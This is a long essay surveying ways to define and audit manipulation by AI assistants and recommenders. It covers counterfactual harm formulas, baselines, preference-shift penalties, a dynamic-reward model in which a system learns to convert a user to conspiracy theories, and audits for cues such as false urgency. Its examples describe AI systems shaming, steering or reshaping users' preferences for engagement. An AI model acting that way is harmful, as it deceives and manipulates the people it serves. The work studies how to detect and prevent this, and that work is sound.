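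The encouragement to the smoker passes the test, because four days without a cigarette is a real achievement and is relevant to whether she should abandon the attempt now. The story about the man with the photograph passes if it is true and the assistant doesn't imply that his method works for most people. The medical chatbot may begin with survival but must also mention the deaths, and it should say so if it favours the operation. The sponsored charger fails the test unless it is the best choice.

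The rule would still forbid some harmless things if a labeller read it literally. A joke that relaxes a nervous user and a kind word to someone whose dog has died would both fail, because neither draws attention to a relevant fact. The developer could exempt ordinary courtesy as long as it doesn't depend on what the user decides. This would allow an assistant to be friendly to everyone, but not to turn cold when a user declines an upgrade. The exemption would still leave out some acceptable changes in tone, such as a good friend's when someone says he is driving home drunk.

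A ban on non-rational influence would also permit some steering. The Encyclopedia notes that even purely informative nudges may influence people by selecting which facts they see, since nutrition labels draw a shopper's attention to health and away from taste. An assistant could give a user six true and relevant points in favour of a loan and one against it, all in plain words and without exaggeration. It could also recommend the loan openly and sincerely, and the ban would allow every sentence. To catch this, a labeller would have to know which facts the assistant left out.

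## How could one tell that an influence harmed the person?

An assistant may give a borrower six true points in favour of a loan and one against it, and she may then lose her car because she can't keep up the payments. An auditor applying the harm version of the outcome test checks whether the influence left the person worse off than some baseline, and so could start from the lost car instead of looking for facts the assistant left out. The auditor doesn't need a theory of reasoning, but has to choose which interest to measure, what to compare the result with, how long to wait and how large a loss to count.

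### One saver, three baselines

Suppose a budgeting assistant tells a user she should be ashamed of how little she saves. She was saving $40 a month and now saves $100. She would have saved $60 if the assistant had sent her a leaflet, and $110 if it had given her neutral advice about her income and spending. Assume that saving more is better for this user.

| Baseline | What she would save per month | Effect of the shaming |
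|---|---|---|
| No message | $40 | Gain of $60 |
| Leaflet | $60 | Gain of $40 |
| Neutral advice | $110 | Loss of $10 |

The user's actual savings are the same in every row, but the message counts as manipulation only in the last row. An operator that could choose the baseline would compare its assistant's advice with saying nothing, which makes almost any advice look good.

The right baseline depends on the decision being made. A company deciding whether to offer the assistant at all should compare it with whatever users would do without it. A developer choosing between two versions should compare them with each other, and if she could have shipped the neutral version just as easily, the loss of $10 is hard to defend. A baseline can also be too demanding. If a brilliant adviser could have got the user to $130, using his advice as the baseline would classify the neutral advice as manipulative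 too.

Carroll and colleagues warn against using a person's initial state as the baseline, because people often change, and often for the better, without being manipulated. If the saver got a pay rise in the same month, she might have reached $90 without the shaming. Comparing her $100 with the old $40 would then attribute the whole $60 increase to the shaming, when $50 of it would have happened anyway.

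The user's savings are a good measure of harm only if saving more is better for her. If she found the extra money by not filling a prescription, her bank balance is a poor guide to her interests. El-Sayed and colleagues list eight kinds of harm that AI persuasion can do, including economic, physical and psychological harm, and harm to autonomy. An auditor who counted autonomy among the user's interests would have to decide whether the message damaged her reasoning before deciding whether it harmed her, and so would be applying the process test again. To keep the two tests separate, the auditor has to consider only interests such as money and health, which can be assessed without knowing how the influence worked.

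The time horizon can reverse the result even when everyone agrees on the baseline. Suppose the user saves $100 a month for four months, gets sick of the assistant, deletes it and goes back to saving $40. After four months she has saved $160 more than she would have with the leaflet. After a year the totals are equal at $720, and after two years she has saved $240 less.

The remaining choice is how large a loss must be to count as harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), which concerns software that helps experts make predictions, lets the user set a limit on average harm and then looks for settings that stay below it. This makes the threshold explicit, but someone must still justify the number, as legislators must when they write a law that applies only to significant harm.

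### Harm as a formula

Most philosophers who define harm use some form of the counterfactual comparative account, on which an act harms a person if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a quantity that a machine can calculate. Where one can list the possible outcomes, their formula amounts to:

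> h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every possible y′, and the terms mean the following:

- *a* is the action the system took, here the shaming message, and *ā* is the default action, which serves as the baseline.
- *x* is the context, meaning facts that the action could not affect, such as the user's income that month.
- *y* is what actually happened, and *y′* is something that could have happened under the default action.
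- *P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y)* is the probability that the default action would have led to *y′*, given everything that did happen.
- *U* is the user's utility, a number for how good a situation is by her own preferences.
- *max{0, …}* replaces the difference with zero if she would have been no better off under the default action.

If we measure the saver's utility in dollars and are certain that neutral advice would have led to $110, the harm is $110 − $100 = $10. If the default is the leaflet instead, the difference is negative, so the harm is zero. A matching formula for benefit reverses the subtraction and gives $40 in that case.

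The formula is more informative when the auditor isn't certain what neutral advice would have led to. Suppose it had an equal chance of leading the user to save $150 or $70. The average is still $110, but the expected harm is now half of $50, or $25, and the expected benefit is half of $30, or $15. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility, which is still a loss of $10. An auditor who looked only at that difference would not know whether the message certainly cost her $10 or risked costing her $50.

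Their main example is a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%. Four in five patients survive with either treatment. The first kills no one, but half of the people killed by the second, a tenth of all patients, would have lived without it. Two styles of budgeting advice could differ in the same way. Both might raise average saving by $50, one by helping nearly everybody a little and the other by scaring most users into saving more while driving a few to give up on saving.

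A developer who cares about those few can subtract a penalty from utility, equal to the harm multiplied by λ, a number she sets higher the more strongly she wants to avoid causing harm. Richens and colleagues applied this idea to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole and found that a dose below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the treatment effect. Nobody has shown that the same holds for messages, but a developer has reason to check whether a slightly less effective message would do much less harm.

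The probability in the formula is hard to obtain because nobody can watch the same user receive both messages. If an experimenter shames one random group and advises another, she learns how the averages differ, but not which individuals would have done better in the other group. Richens and colleagues calculate the probability from a causal model, a set of equations describing how each outcome depends on its causes and on chance. If the equations are wrong, the calculated harm will be wrong too. Without a full model, researchers can sometimes still calculate an upper limit on the harm.

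Training an AI on results and user ratings may not avoid these problems. Richens and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any objective based on these will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in conditions, even if the developer retrains the system. They call an action needlessly harmful if another action would have been less harmful and at least as good for the user on average. The proof does not show that such a change in conditions is likely.

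### The case for judging by results

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) defines manipulation by its process. He counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. He thinks manipulation offends against autonomy and dignity, but he also gives a welfarist objection, based on how well people's lives go, which is the best argument for caring about harm. Following John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, he holds that people generally know their own interests best, so someone who wanted a person to do well could inform her and let her choose. Someone who manipulates her instead is probably pursuing his own interests, and Sunstein says we can see him in some cases as a kind of thief.

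*Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) argues that a manipulator replaces a person's choice about their own life with that of an outsider, who probably knows less about it and lacks critical information. For example, a budgeting assistant could shame a user into saving $100 without having been told that she was keeping cash free for her mother's rent.

On this argument, the rule against manipulation is a heuristic. Sunstein says it generally works well but can lead to serious errors when the manipulator is well informed and cares about the chooser. His example is a smoker who desperately wants to quit and could benefit greatly from being manipulated. If the rule only exists to protect welfare, an auditor with good evidence about welfare should be able to overrule it, and the harm version lets her do so.

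The argument also applies to the auditor, since she is an outsider too. If users know best, she isn't entitled to decide that a larger bank balance is good for a particular user. She can reduce the problem by measuring progress towards goals the user stated before the influence began, but this won't help with a user who never stated any.

It is also less clear that an AI system has less information than the person it advises. An assistant connected to a user's accounts may have records of three subscriptions she has forgotten. She would still have to tell it what she wants the money for, and better information doesn't make its operator care about her. I would therefore be surprised if many commercial products met Sunstein's conditions for an exception, although a public stop-smoking service might.

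### Manipulation that helps

A buyer may love a car that a salesman manipulated her into buying. Sunstein uses this case against Barnhill's clause about self-interest and says the influence was still manipulation, even if we think it was justified. Barnhill can answer that her clause concerns what typically serves people's interests. That answer can't rescue the harm version, which depends on how the influence affected this particular buyer, who is happy with the car.

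The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class. The class opens new careers to her and makes her better at examining her own beliefs, so it serves her interests and arguably increases her autonomy. The case of the man who manipulates a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner is harder, because he is helping her do what she chose. The harm version permits both influences.

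Philosophers who think manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy could agree with that verdict and say that neither influence was wrong. But it seems that the man should have helped her without manipulation if he could, which is hard to explain if he did nothing objectionable. They could more plausibly reply that he undermined her autonomy for an evening but strengthened it overall. The temporary loss of autonomy explains why an honest method would have been better, and the overall gain explains why he was justified anyway. People who think it wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to increase it later will reject this reply.

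Renzo objects that someone who manipulates a woman for her own good makes her happiness his goal but doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue her own ends. This objection doesn't depend on her losing anything, now or later, so no measurement of her interests would detect the problem.

How much the harm version permits here depends on the baseline. Compared with saying nothing, the teacher's manipulation did the student a great deal of good, but it did her no good if she would have enrolled after he told her frankly what the class would do for her. With honest advice as the baseline, the harm version permits manipulation only where it works at least as well as honesty. A developer could also require the honest method whenever the two work equally well, but she would need a reason other than harm.

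### Failed attempts and small losses

If a parent deletes a fraudster's message without reading it, she loses nothing, so the harm version of the test implies that nobody manipulated her. Whether the fraudster is guilty of manipulation then depends on how the parent handles spam. The test would also clear a chatbot that tried to frighten a thousand test users into buying insurance and failed every time, even if it failed only because it was clumsy.

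The developer can fix this by judging expected harm before anyone knows the outcome. Richens and colleagues calculate expected harm by averaging their formula over an action's possible outcomes. The fraudster's message had some chance of emptying an account, so its expected harm was above zero. This fix works less well for the clumsy chatbot, whose chance of success may be close to zero. The developer would still want to know about the chatbot, because the next model may be better at frightening people.

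A threshold for individual harm can also miss small losses spread across many people. If a chatbot steered five million subscribers to a plan that cost each of them 40 cents a month more than they needed to pay, no individual loss would exceed a sensible threshold, but the operator would collect an extra $2 million a month. An auditor could apply the threshold to the total instead, but then a large enough product would fail over trivial flaws.

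Judging an influence by its total benefit can also lead one to excuse manipulation. Sunstein imagines officials warning people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change some habit, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He regards this as mildly manipulative, because the officials chose the frightening version of the figures, but possibly justified if it saves enough lives. If ten million people changed the habit, about 200 fewer would die, but almost all of the ten million would have received a warning designed to alarm them without benefiting from it.

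### Honest advice that ends badly

El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person whom someone persuades to feed a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The reasons were good and the adviser was sincere. Compared with almost any other dinner, the result was terrible, so the harm version condemns the advice as manipulation. (Strictly, the child suffers the harm and someone else received the advice, so the auditor must also count harm to third parties or treat the child's health as one of that person's interests.)

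Counterfactual harm at least excludes bad luck that would have happened without the advice. Richens and colleagues imagine Alice, who has already invested $80 in the stock market when her AI assistant finds a trade that will certainly earn her another $10. If the market then falls and she loses $50 instead of $60, the assistant hasn't harmed her. But the allergic reaction would not have happened without the meal, so the exclusion doesn't apply to it.

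Judging the advice by its expected harm helps somewhat. If few children have the allergy and the meal is otherwise healthy, the advice's expected benefit outweighed its small expected harm. Asking about allergies first would still have been better, so the developer should add that question, although the assistant that omitted it was careless rather than manipulative.

Sometimes no extra question would help. *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful* discusses a dispute about diet in which both camps have scientific arguments and a layperson can't tell whose are stronger. Which side convinces her may depend on which she hears first, and the choice could have disastrous effects on her health. An assistant that honestly presented one camp's case might ruin her health, while another that honestly presented the other camp's case might improve it. On the harm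 version, only the first assistant would have manipulated her, though nobody could have said in advance which of the two would harm her.

### Can honest argument be wrongful?

These cases count against the harm version only if honest argument is never wrongful. Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* that it sometimes is. By their deliberately strict standard, one person rationally persuades another if he changes her attitude only by giving her reasons, she changes it because she recognises those reasons, and he intends all of this. Each reason must be a fact that really counts in favour of the attitude, and he must state it openly.

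Mitchell and Douglas then list five features that plausibly make an influence wrongful. It may interfere with autonomy, induce a mistake, treat the person as less than an equal, lead to harm, or come from someone who lacks the standing to exert it. They assume that each feature does make an influence wrongful, though like many critics of manipulation, they mean only *pro tanto* wrong. They then show that rational persuasion can have any of these features.

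In one of Mitchell and Douglas's cases, Bertha has just discovered that she is pregnant and wants time to think about whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, presses her with good arguments for one option. Bertha chooses that option, but would have chosen the other if she had thought the matter through herself. Mitchell and Douglas say that Alice has harmed Bertha by the standard of Bertha's own values, even if Bertha never finds out. An auditor could hardly detect this harm, because that would require knowing what Bertha would have decided alone, but could easily see that Alice gave insistent advice that nobody had asked for.

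In another case, Daphne knows that a shop has closed unexpectedly. She tells Charles that it usually opens at this hour, that it is a weekday and that nobody he has spoken to mentioned a closure. Everything she says is true, and Charles wastes a trip. Under the harm version, Daphne manipulates Charles if a wasted trip exceeds the threshold. Under the trickery account, her behavior counts as manipulation more directly, because she intended to give him a false belief. One could reasonably doubt that this is rational persuasion, because she relied on Charles expecting her to mention anything important she knew. The assistant that gave six points for the loan and one against relied on the same expectation.

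Mitchell and Douglas think the internet makes such wrongs more common and more serious, because people can reach huge audiences quickly and choose exactly who receives which argument. They acknowledge that in one study of the 2018 Texas midterm elections, targeted digital advertisements had almost no overall effect on turnout, though advertisements about abortion raised it by 1.86 percentage points among women in competitive districts. Another study found that the benefits of targeting were limited and depended on context. But weak evidence that convinces only a small share of readers can still mislead many people if its audience is large enough.

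Their argument makes the harm version's mistakes look less serious for a developer who wants to forbid all wrongful influence. She may have good reason to stop an assistant from pressing arguments on someone in Bertha's position, whether or not anyone calls that manipulation. But the argument doesn't excuse the mistake in the case of the meal. Although harm is on the list of features, an adviser who couldn't have known about the allergy seems unlucky rather than guilty, and an assistant would learn nothing about honesty from a standard that treated him like Daphne.

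### Harm without a wrong

Gibert claims that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, which offers a way to separate these cases. The person who served the meal suffered something dreadful but can't complain that a careful adviser infringed a right. A subscriber who pays 40 cents too much because a chatbot misstated the price can complain that it infringed her rights, however small her loss.

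The view is harder to apply to manipulation that does someone good. If the man lies to the woman about her former partner to stop her going back, he may infringe her right to the truth. If he uses only facts to make her feel guilty about wavering, it isn't obvious which right he infringes. It is also unclear which right the assistant infringes in the saver's case, unless it went through her purchases without permission. Gibert could accept that these influences aren't wrong. She could also add a right against shaming or guilt trips, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory becomes ad hoc unless we already have reason to believe in the rights it uses.

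A developer who adopted Gibert's view could check for infringements of many of these rights as soon as the assistant replied, without waiting to see whether the customer lost money. But the developer would no longer be using the harm version, because a chatbot that lies about a price infringes the customer's right not to be deceived even if the purchase benefits her.

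## What if the influence changes what the person wants?

The harm version uses a single set of preferences to score a person's life with and without the influence. This works for a saver who wants money in the bank throughout. It fails when the influence changes the person's preferences, because the auditor could then score the same life by either the original preferences or the changed ones.

Suppose Nina spends her free evenings reading novels. She rates an evening of reading 8 out of 10 and an evening of scrolling through short videos 2. She then installs an app whose assistant suggests videos. Three months later, she scrolls every evening and rates scrolling 9 and reading 3. Compared with an evening of reading, each evening of scrolling is a loss of 6 by her earlier preferences and a gain of 6 by her later ones. Both calculations use the same baseline, so a better baseline won't settle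 whether she is better off.

An auditor who compares the 9 Nina gets now with the 8 she used to get can conclude that she is slightly better off only by assuming that she uses the scale the same way she did before. By the same comparison, the auditor would approve of anything that made her easier to please. If scrolling made her lose sleep or money, the auditor could still count those losses as harms, but many changes of taste cause neither.

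The endorsement version instead depends on whether the person would approve of the change. It applies to Nina's move from 8 and 2 to 3 and 9, rather than to her evenings. A *meta-preference* is approval or disapproval of one's own preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that the designers of recommenders, which choose what a feed or shop shows each user, have to learn users' meta-preferences, because people want some changes in their tastes whether or not the recommender caused them. Someone who asks an app to get her to like vegetables would be disappointed if her tastes stayed the same.

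### Whom to ask

Before the change, Nina would have been appalled by it, but now she is content and thinks she used to be a snob about videos. Nobody can apply the endorsement version without first deciding whether her earlier or later view counts.

Asking the earlier self protects Nina, because the app can't tamper with an answer she gave before installing it. But suppose a school makes its fourteen-year-olds study statistics, though none of them wants to. At thirty they are all glad they did, and they now care whether a figure in a newspaper is right, which they didn't at fourteen. Their earlier selves would all have rejected the class. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of a similar problem with personal assistants, which become steadily more misaligned if they hold users to their past preferences while the users and their society change.

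Judging the influence by the person's later preferences gives the right answer for the statistics class but the wrong one for Nina. It also gives the developer a bad training signal. If the developer rewards the assistant according to how Nina rates her evenings at the end, an assistant that finds her good novels gets a reward of 8 and one that turns her into a scroller gets 9, so training would favour the second.

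The strength of this incentive depends on when Nina gives her ratings. Suppose the conversion takes ten evenings, and she rates each evening as it happens. She gives those ten a 2 instead of an 8, so the assistant loses 60 points, and every evening afterwards earns one point more than reading would have. The conversion raises the assistant's total only after the seventieth evening, so a developer would protect her by counting only the first month's ratings, but not by counting six months' worth. If Nina instead looks back and rates every evening by her new taste, even the ten she disliked become 9s, and the conversion raises the total as soon as it is complete.

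Perhaps both the earlier and the later self should have to approve. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues suggest something like this for social media. A platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. They add that platforms have a conflict of interest over some of the answers, and that respecting other answers may be unethical. Requiring both approvals protects Nina, but it still forbids the statistics class. It can also permit too much. Suppose a man's enjoyment of betting is at 7 and he would like it to be higher. An app raises it to 9 by showing him a stream of near misses that make him think he is about to win. Both of his selves approve, even though neither understands his chances of winning.

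That suggests asking an informed self whom the influence has never touched. This imaginary Nina knows how the app picks its videos and what months of scrolling are like, but still has her old tastes. She would probably reject the change, and the gambler's counterpart would probably reject his. But the test fails for a man who could learn to follow a string quartet by going to a series of concerts. His informed self has read everything about quartets and knows how much he would come to enjoy them, but without the concerts he still hears scraping. He can approve of the change only by trusting a taste he doesn't share, and it is hard to see why Nina shouldn't trust her future love of scrolling in the same way.

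### What would she have come to want anyway?

Researchers cannot observe what a person would want if informed and uninfluenced, so they have looked for a proxy. In an early attempt, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues ideally wanted to know how a user's preferences would develop if the user were omniscient and had full control over the process. Since no such users exist, they substituted users who see randomly chosen items, and called the resulting changes in preferences *natural preference shifts*.

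The method has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what past users saw and what they picked, so that it infers the preferences behind the choices and how those preferences move.
2. Use the model to simulate the same users with a new recommender and with the random one.
3. Take the items users choose under the new recommender and score them by the preferences the users would have had under the random one.

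If users value these items much more by their new preferences than by their natural ones, the recommender may have shifted them in a way they wouldn't want. The researchers turned this into a penalty. During training, the recommender earns the sum of three scores for each item it chooses, based on the user's current, initial and natural preferences. Suppose random suggestions would have left Nina valuing reading at 7 and scrolling at 3. Converting her to scrolling would earn 9 + 2 + 3 = 14 an evening, while leaving her tastes unchanged and suggesting reading would earn 8 + 8 + 7 = 23.

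The experiment used simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, and most started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices more predictable around two other directions, so that a recommender could raise engagement by shifting users' preferences toward them. The scores below come from training and testing with full knowledge of how the users changed.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
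|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender kept users engaged with content they would have found worthless or worse, judged both by their initial preferences and by those they would have had without its influence. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper describes the loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising might consider it substantial.

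A real developer wouldn't know how users change and would have to rely on the learned model. Among recommenders trained that way, the one with the penalty still did far better on the three scores combined, 15.52 against 3.36. However, the learned model estimated the worse recommender's score at 7.17, about twice its true score. An auditor with only the model would have ranked the two correctly but underestimated the problem.

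These results show that the penalty works on users as simple as the simulated ones. They are weaker evidence that the penalty produces changes people would endorse, because the researchers judged the penalised recommender by the same three scores they had trained it on. Carroll and colleagues also say they set up the simulation so that a recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, which won't happen in every real setting.

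The natural baseline has a more basic weakness, which the 2023 paper concedes. Users left alone might drift towards polarised politics, and it isn't clear whether leaving them alone means a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. If Nina would otherwise have installed a rival video app, her natural shift was towards scrolling, and converting her would mostly escape the penalty. The fourteen-year-olds would naturally go on not caring about statistics, so the penalty would count against teaching them.

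### Eight objectives

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared the natural baseline with seven other ways of deciding whose preferences count. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that learns from reward. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step.

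The 2024 model, a *dynamic reward* Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, θ. This covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she evaluates what happens. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the transition rule

> T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from θ to θ′. Every event can therefore have several scores. The researchers call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no way of behaving is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have. Nina's case is ambiguous in this sense.

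In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently scores this at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he believes the theories, he scores seeing more of them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, showing him the theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, so a system that plans three steps ahead will convert him. The researchers prove a general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average without it, influence is always optimal over a long enough planning horizon.

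| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Rewards converting Bob if the system plans far enough ahead |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards converting Bob even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early preferences, and can still reward changing them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on the natural course, and can still reward influence |
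| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system must leave their natural course unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, with no regard for later steps | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and it can still reward influence |
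| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

A system can serve a person's initial preferences by changing what that person wants. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the system keeps pushing because it still serves his original ambition. Initial preferences can also be bad. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when the developer records his preferences, the system will lead him back to them whenever he begins to doubt them.

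Privileged reward is the entry in the table that comes closest to asking what an informed version of the person would want. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could find this out. They point out that the philosopher Roderick Firth, who proposed judging things as an ideal observer would, required the observer to be omniscient.

The last objective, ParetoUD, is the group's own proposal and a strict form of asking both selves. The system's behaviour must be at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have. It must also be impossible to improve the behaviour by one of those reward functions without making it worse by another. This forbids the app from converting Nina, because the Nina who loves reading would object. But it also forbids an assistant from recommending a good novel if a Nina who loved scrolling would rather it hadn't. The objective lets this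 second Nina block honest help even if she never exists, because the assistant could create her, though only through manipulation.

The researchers accept that ParetoUD often leaves only inaction, and say this may be a reason to ask whether to build the system. That would be sensible advice about Bob's feed, but it applies equally to software that teaches statistics. Their deliberately tiny examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't measure how often it would fail with real users.

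### Limits on the change

Later work has mostly stopped looking for a perfect judge. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, which makes the objective trivial. This isn't quite right, because inaction always passes the first condition but fails the second if some other permitted behaviour is better by one reward function and no worse by the rest. Still, their practical worry that the objective would usually recommend doing nothing is hard to dismiss.

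Their alternative keeps the person's later self as judge but restricts what the system may do to her before she gives her opinion. The total shift in her preferences from a baseline must stay within a limit, and so must its speed. The system must not increase the factual errors her preferences depend on. Another condition concerns conflicts between her short-term wants and deeper commitments, and a final one concerns keeping her options open when the system is unsure what she wants.

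The limit on total change would stop Nina's app. Her reading fell by 5 points and her scrolling rose by 7, so if she would otherwise have stayed the same, a budget of 4 points rules out the conversion. But the limit doesn't depend on the direction of change, so a literature course that raised someone's reading from 3 to 8 and cut their scrolling from 9 to 2 would use the same 12 points. Kanwal and Tran partly deal with this by letting the baseline vary, so that a developer could compare teaching software with a human tutor rather than with no teaching. They also admit that comparing with no intervention is inadequate if the person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. The condition on factual error is more selective, and it catches the betting app because the near misses gave the man a false idea of his chances. The proposal is so far a sketch without an experiment,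 and it leaves the budgets and the measure of distance open.

It also matters when someone asks the later self. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes an experiment in which 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them think without recommending anything. A control group read a fixed set of considerations written by AI. Immediately afterwards, those who had chatted gave personal concerns more weight relative to social ones than the control group did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. By the next task, which they did without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

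A temporary shift can have permanent results. If someone accepts a job in another city during those few minutes, she may have her old priorities back when she reviews the decision a week later, but she will already have the job. Asking what she thought of the chatbot would not help either, since participants' opinions of the systems did not predict whose priorities had shifted. The experiment did not measure whether people approved of the shift. It also can't show whether a friend would have had the same effect, because the control group read a text rather than talking to anyone.

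### Is this still an outcome test?

Carroll and colleagues describe a second case with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, looking at her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores the nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she scores it at 100 and says the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it to. Many people would side with the later Diana and the earlier Bob. A rule that uses only the numbers can't support both judgments, because the numbers are the same in both cases.

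The missing fact could be how the change came about, but the cases also differ in their results. Conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise is usually healthy, so an auditor could separate the cases on those grounds. A cleaner comparison keeps the result the same. Suppose two people who valued running at 2 now value it at 9. One followed an app's suggestion to try short runs for six weeks and noticed that she slept better. The other used an app that praised him at unpredictable moments and responded coldly whenever he rested, until rest days made him anxious. Both say they approve of the change. His approval seems to count for less than hers, and the only difference is how each came to give it.

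A defender of the outcome test could say that the auditor need only tell the man how the app worked, ask again whether he approves, and accept his answer. Any developer should be willing to do this, but the second answer may come from the same anxiety as the first. An app that can make someone love running may also be able to make him glad that it conditioned him. Asking whether he approves of how he came to approve raises the same problem again. At some point the auditor has to reject an approval because of what produced it, and she can't do that by asking for another approval.

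The same problem arises in writing rules for labelling conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real chatbot use for signs that people are losing control of their own judgments. Its labelling rules count a change of values as genuine moral learning only if the user has reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and come to feel that it represents her own values. The last condition is endorsement, while the first two concern her reasoning. Without those two, a labeller would have to count it as moral learning whenever a user adopted a chatbot's values wholesale and felt that they were her own.

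So the informed-self version combines process and outcome tests. It uses a process condition to determine whose approval counts, then uses that approval to reach the verdict. Like the harm version, it still does not flag failed attempts at manipulation.

The process condition can be fairly modest, though. A court can exclude a bribed witness without a complete theory of honest persuasion, and an auditor can disqualify approval that rests on induced anxiety or a false belief without classifying every influence on the person. The auditor also no longer needs a judge who was unaffected by the influence. The man who learned to follow quartets by listening to them may judge the influence himself, and so may the former pupils at thirty. Whether the later Nina may do so depends on how her preferences changed, which her four numbers don't show. She might have watched some good videos and found that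 she had been wrong about them, or the app might have started the next video every night when she was too tired to put the phone down.

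## Can an auditor check an AI against a list of techniques?

An auditor who wanted to know how the app changed Nina's tastes could begin by reading what its assistant wrote. To do this for thousands of users, the auditor would need a list of manipulative cues to look for, which are techniques such as false urgency or appeals to guilt.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose an airline is about to release a chatbot that advises customers whose flights it has cancelled. An audit would go roughly like this:

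1. *Write the list.* The auditor defines each technique precisely enough for two strangers to apply it in the same way. False urgency might mean stating or implying a deadline that doesn't exist.
2. *Elicit conversations.* She writes customer messages, or has a language model play the customer, and records the chatbot's replies.
3. *Label each reply.* A person or an LLM judge (a language model that labels another model's replies) decides which techniques each reply contains.
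4. *Validate the labels.* Several people label a sample without knowing which model wrote it, and the auditor compares their labels with the judge's.
5. *Report a rate.* She might find false urgency in 3% of 2,000 replies to ordinary questions about refunds.

The rate measures the chatbot's propensity, meaning how often it uses the techniques. It doesn't measure what they do to customers.

Small choices in how an audit is set up can change its result. A judge that sees only the sentence "this offer ends at midnight" can't tell whether the urgency is false, so the auditor has to supply the airline's actual terms. She also has to test the chatbot with the airline's instructions in place, because a model that behaves well without them may behave differently when told to sell vouchers.

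### A map of techniques

El-Sayed and colleagues offer a detailed starting point for a list. They map six psychological mechanisms of persuasion to the model features that contribute to them. They compiled the map from workshops and research in psychology, human-computer interaction and other fields, then ranked the mechanisms by risk of process harm.

| Mechanism | Examples of model features | Risk of process harm |
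|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Claiming to be human, faking expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Guilt, fearmongering, gaslighting, threats, pressure to conform | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I", using a human name, simulating emotion | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, mirroring the user, agreeing with whatever the user thinks | Intermediate |
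| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, decoy options, an opening figure that colours later judgments, cherry-picked facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering details about the user, adapting to the user's views, mood or personality | Lower |

Personalisation ranks low because it is compatible with honest argument. An assistant can recommend the train to a hurried traveller because it is fast and to an environmentalist because it is clean. But personalisation also makes other techniques more effective. For example, a model can use information about a user's anxiety to target them with appeals to fear.

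An auditor would do better to use the map to decide where to look than to treat it as a checklist of forbidden behaviour. The map includes politeness because people trust polite systems, and that trust makes both good and bad advice more convincing. An auditor who flagged every technique on the map would therefore flag nearly every reply. After using the map to decide where to look, she could write narrower rules, such as one against unearned praise just before a request to buy something.

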